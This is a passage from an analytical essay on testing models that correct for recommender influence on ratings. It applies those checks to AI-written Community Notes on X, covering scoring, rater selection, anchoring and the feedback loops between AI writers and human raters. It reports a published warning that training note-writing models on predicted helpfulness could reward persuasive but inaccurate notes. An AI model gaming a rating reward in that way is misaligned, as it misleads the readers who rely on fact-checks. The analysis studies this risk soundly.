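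The analyst applies the model to each half separately, without including the promotion in its input. The two halves were alike at the start, so a model that removes the recommender's influence should give them the same corrected ratings. If the gap shrinks from 0.20 stars to 0.05, the model has removed three-quarters of the planted influence. If the gap stays at 0.20, the model has removed none of it. If the promoted half ends up 0.20 stars lower than the other, the model has removed twice as much as the promotion added.

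A model could also close the gap by making everyone's ratings more alike. The analyst should therefore test the model on data with no influence to remove, where any correction is an error. The deconvolution formula with *α* = 1 would fail this test because it would still reduce a strength of 1 to 0.62.

A test of the model needs ratings that were influenced by something other than the model itself. If an analyst generates artificial ratings with the same series that the formula inverts, the formula will recover the unaffected ratings perfectly, whether or not real recommenders work that way. A simulation can be a harder test if it includes effects the model ignores, such as anchoring or stricter standards, but an experiment on real people is better still.

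MusicLab provides data for testing methods that reconstruct unaffected ratings. In its fourth experiment, which Salganik documents, 3,984 people saw songs ranked by popularity after the researchers had inverted the starting download counts. For example, one song with 10 real downloads began with 31. Another 3,997 people saw the songs in random order without counts. An analyst could apply a method to the ratings from the people who saw false counts, then check whether the corrected preferences are closer than the raw ones to the preferences of the people who saw no counts.

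An analyst would need to compare individual songs, because the overall averages hardly differ: 2.64 and 2.60 stars in the two groups with inverted counts, and 2.63 in the group without counts. The experiment is therefore a better test of corrections for what people choose than of corrections for how strictly they score. It also took place over single visits to a website, so a method that passed could still miss the effects of years of use.

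To test the model on longer-term effects, a service could give some new subscribers random lists for a year and leave their records out of the model's training. If the model predicts what they choose and how they rate fixed items, the service has more reason to use it for long-standing subscribers, assuming they respond as newcomers do. The service should also compare the size of the correction with the model's error on the newcomers. If that error is typically 0.05 stars, a correction of 0.20 may be worth making, but a correction of 0.05 could easily make the labels worse.

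## Applying the checks to AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since September 2025, programs have also written notes, and at least one of them learns from the ratings. X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can try some of the checks on a live system.

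### How ratings decide which notes appear

The scoring algorithm counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0. It uses matrix factorisation, which explains a large table of ratings by assigning a few numbers to each rater and each note. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the predicted rating as

*r* = *μ* + *h* + *i* + *f* × *g*,

where *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, *h* is the rater's leniency, *f* is the rater's viewpoint, *g* is the note's slant and *i* is the note's helpfulness to people of any viewpoint. The algorithm picks the numbers that fit the ratings best, with a penalty for large values. In the version they studied, a note appears under the post if *i* is at least 0.4.

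Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either −1 or +1. Ignoring the penalties, a note that both sides rate 0.7 on average gets an *i* of 0.5 and appears. A note that gets 1 from everyone on one side and 0 from everyone on the other gets an *i* of 0.3 and a *g* of 0.5, so it stays hidden. It would stay hidden even if 90% of its raters came from the side that liked it, which would make its raw average 0.9. The score therefore measures agreement between people who usually disagree, rather than accuracy.

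### The loop between AI writers and raters

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed letting language models write notes while only humans rate them. Three of the nine authors worked on Community Notes at X. The group also proposed "reinforcement learning from community feedback", in which a model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft and combines the predictions into an expected *i*. This value is the reward for training the note-writing model. They warned that this could reward persuasive but inaccurate notes, or make all notes bland, and suggested also rewarding novelty.

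*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes what X has built since. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are assessing their own system. Their largest AI writer, the Community Writer, is in effect a recommender, because it tries to submit only notes that volunteers will find helpful.

| Step | Status |
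|---|---|
| A model picks posts that seem likely to get a helpful note | Documented; it learns from the outcomes of earlier posts |
| Language models draft notes | Documented; one has had extra training on what people found helpful, which Miller and colleagues describe only in general terms |
| Other models filter the drafts | Documented; one compares each draft with the writer's 100 latest helpful notes and 100 latest failures |
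| Volunteers rate the notes | Documented; only humans rate |
| A model deletes notes that seem likely to fail | Documented; it checks the ratings every minute and can act after three |
| Results determine how much an AI writer may submit | Documented; a net success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500 |
| Training rewards a predicted *i* and novelty | Proposed in 2025 |
| The scoring algorithm treats AI-written notes differently | A research question in the 2025 proposal |

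X also runs a faster loop that needs no retraining. Since February 2026, the language model Grok has drafted "collaborative notes", which it revises after volunteers rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions up to 5 May, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions. The researchers work at the University of Washington, though two of them also worked with X staff on the 2025 proposal.

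De and colleagues found that the last version of an AI-written note scored higher on average than the first, and the best version higher still. They credit human feedback, but chance probably explains some of the gain. The system replaces a note more readily when it scores badly, and a note with an unluckily low score tends to score higher next time even if the new text is no better. Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain further. The raters also changed, since only 40.9% of those who rated a first version rated the second. The paper suggests calibrating the scores using people who rated both versions, which would help.

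Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human-written ones. A shortage of raters explains at least part of this low rate. A note generally needs ten ratings to reach that status, and the median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions.

### What the 86.0% growth measures

Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped increase the daily number of notes rated helpful and shown on X by 86.0%. The figure compares the 28 days up to 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer joined, with the 28 days up to 20 September 2026. The comparison counts human and AI notes together and has no control group, so other changes at X or in the news could account for part of the growth.

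The Community Writer wrote 52% of helpful notes in June 2026. If its share was the same in September, everyone else wrote 0.48 × 186 ≈ 89 helpful notes for every 100 that appeared a year earlier. AI notes may have displaced some human ones. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no human note. Miller and colleagues treat these posts as extra coverage, but some people may have chosen not to write a note because an AI note was already there.

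However, human participation was already falling. The news outlet Indicator reported in 2025 that the number of people writing notes each month had mostly declined that year. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the think tank R Street, found that people still wrote a fairly stable 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, which makes it unlikely that AI writers displaced much human writing early on.

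None of this shows that raters have changed. If writers submit more notes of the same quality and raters keep the same standard, more notes will be rated helpful.

### Who rates and which notes reach them

A small group of raters supplies most of the labels. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of ratings and the top 10% gave 61.5%. People who rate collaborative notes have given an average of 936 ratings each, compared with 252 for people who rate other notes, and De and colleagues found that their viewpoints are more polarised. The scoring formula adjusts for raters' viewpoint and leniency, but not for their patience or expertise. This matters because raters tend to skip notes on hard-to-check claims rather than reject them, according to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026).

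The Community Writer also selects which posts it writes notes for. Its largest feed of candidate posts included 73.4% of the posts on which a human wrote a helpful note. After its model discarded the less promising posts, that figure was 55.8%. The model learns from whether any writer's note on a post became helpful. If the Community Writer skips a post and nobody else writes a note on it, the post would therefore count as one without a helpful note in the next training set, even if a note would have succeeded. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. X could find out by having the Community Writer draft notes for a small random sample of the posts its model rejects.

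Early deletion can hide mistakes in the same way. If 70% of raters would call a note helpful, there is still a 2.7% chance that none of the first three would. If the Community Writer then deletes the note, it never receives the favourable ratings from later raters.

Timing affects the ratings too. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months. They work at MIT, but both contributed to the 2025 proposal, and they thank three X employees for discussions. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Human notes averaged 110 ratings and AI notes 60, and the penalty in the scoring formula pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. This removes the difference in who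 rated, but the result applies only to people willing to rate every note on a post.

The public data list raters under pseudonyms and record when they rated, so anyone can track the mix of raters and weight today's ratings to match an earlier mix. But full selection weighting requires knowing who saw each note, and a volunteer who sees a note and skips it leaves no rating. Only X could log who saw each note or ask random volunteers to rate random notes.

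### What could anchor the raters

On the rating form, a label in purple text marks notes written by a program. Li and Bakker found that politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was almost the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Every AI note carried the label, so the comparison can't separate the label's effect, if any, from that of the text and sources.

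Raters who want to match a note's final verdict might also approve notes because they are labeled as AI-written. In September 2022, X introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a volunteer's rating agrees with a note's final verdict and falls when it doesn't. New volunteers need a minimum score before they can write notes. R Street found that, among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were judged helpful. If X still scores raters this way, someone who didn't read the notes could match more verdicts by approving the AI ones. There is no evidence that raters do this.

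Once a note appears publicly, later raters can also infer that the algorithm approved it. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied the four hours before and after notes appeared. Their data end in July 2024, before AI writers were introduced. When a note appeared, the number of ratings immediately rose by 39.3%, and the number of favourable ratings minus unfavourable ones rose by 0.255 per quarter of an hour. People whose past ratings resembled the author's became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed with the author became more negative.

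This doesn't measure anchoring cleanly. Displaying a note publicly brings in new raters, and a difference between two counts can grow just because both counts grow. Researchers could use the public data to compare notes just above and just below the display threshold, but the displayed notes would still attract different raters.

X could settle the matter by hiding the AI label and the note's status on a random share of rating forms until the rater has submitted a rating. In an experiment it has already run, X allowed a second draft to run alongside the first on a random 10% of the posts for which both of the Community Writer's language models produced an acceptable draft. X could compare ratings of the first notes on those posts with ratings of first notes on posts where the second draft was held back, to see whether reading one note changes how people rate another.

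### Whether the raters' standard has moved

Raters may have changed their judgements in response to the system before AI began writing notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after Rating Impact was introduced. Among raters in the minority viewpoint group, the average distance from the political centre fell from 0.522 to 0.413. In a fixed group of 1,202 people, the correlation between ratings and how well a note matched the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

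The researchers conclude that minority raters began to conform. That is plausible, but Rating Impact applied to everyone, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. X also began to display notes publicly in November 2022, soon after introducing the rule. The researchers found that existing raters moved more than newcomers, but both groups were subject to the rule when they were measured. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that the system changed its raters, and it can't show an effect of AI writers.

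No published study seems to have tested whether raters have become stricter since AI writers joined. The share of notes with helpful status fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). But that drop came before AI writers joined, and the notes themselves were different.

The scoring formula can't distinguish stricter raters from worse notes either. Suppose every rater becomes stricter by 0.05, and the algorithm fits one leniency value to each person's whole history. If we ignore the penalties, new notes that would have scored 0.42 will score about 0.37 and stay hidden, as if their quality had fallen. An AI writer trained on those results would adapt to the stricter standard.

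Researchers could search public data for near-identical notes on recurring scams and compare their ratings over time. This is a rough check, because the posts and raters would still vary. X could run a proper fixed-item check by including old posts and their notes among those it asks people to rate. If about 60% of ratings are favourable, X would need about 9,400 independent ratings in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points. Ratings of the same note are not independent, so X would need to spread them over many notes.

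### Whether any raters remain unexposed

A researcher can use enrolment status in the public data to identify AI accounts, and then list volunteers who have never rated an AI-written note. But these volunteers are not an unaffected comparison group, because notes rated helpful appear to everyone on X. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Unapproved drafts can also reach people outside the programme. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a false draft note about a protest video that spread through screenshots.

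People who have rated no AI notes may also have avoided them on purpose. De and colleagues found that 4.8% of suggestions on collaborative notes were objections to using AI at all.

Comparing raters with different exposure to AI notes could still provide a warning, as comparing light and heavy users of a film service can. R Street found that AI accounts wrote 0.2% of notes in September 2025 and 12.7% in March 2026. If people who rated many AI notes in those months became stricter about human notes than people who rated few did, X would have reason to investigate. Ratings from before September 2025 would show whether the two groups' ratings were already diverging.

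Only X could create a randomised holdout. It would have to hide AI-written notes from a random group of new volunteers, both on the rating form and under posts, then ask them and a comparison group to rate the same notes. People in the holdout would miss some corrections to false posts, so X should ask for their consent and limit how long the holdout lasts. Most new volunteers will already have read AI-written notes as ordinary users, so to measure the whole effect, X would have to start the holdout when people open an account and wait for some of them to become raters.
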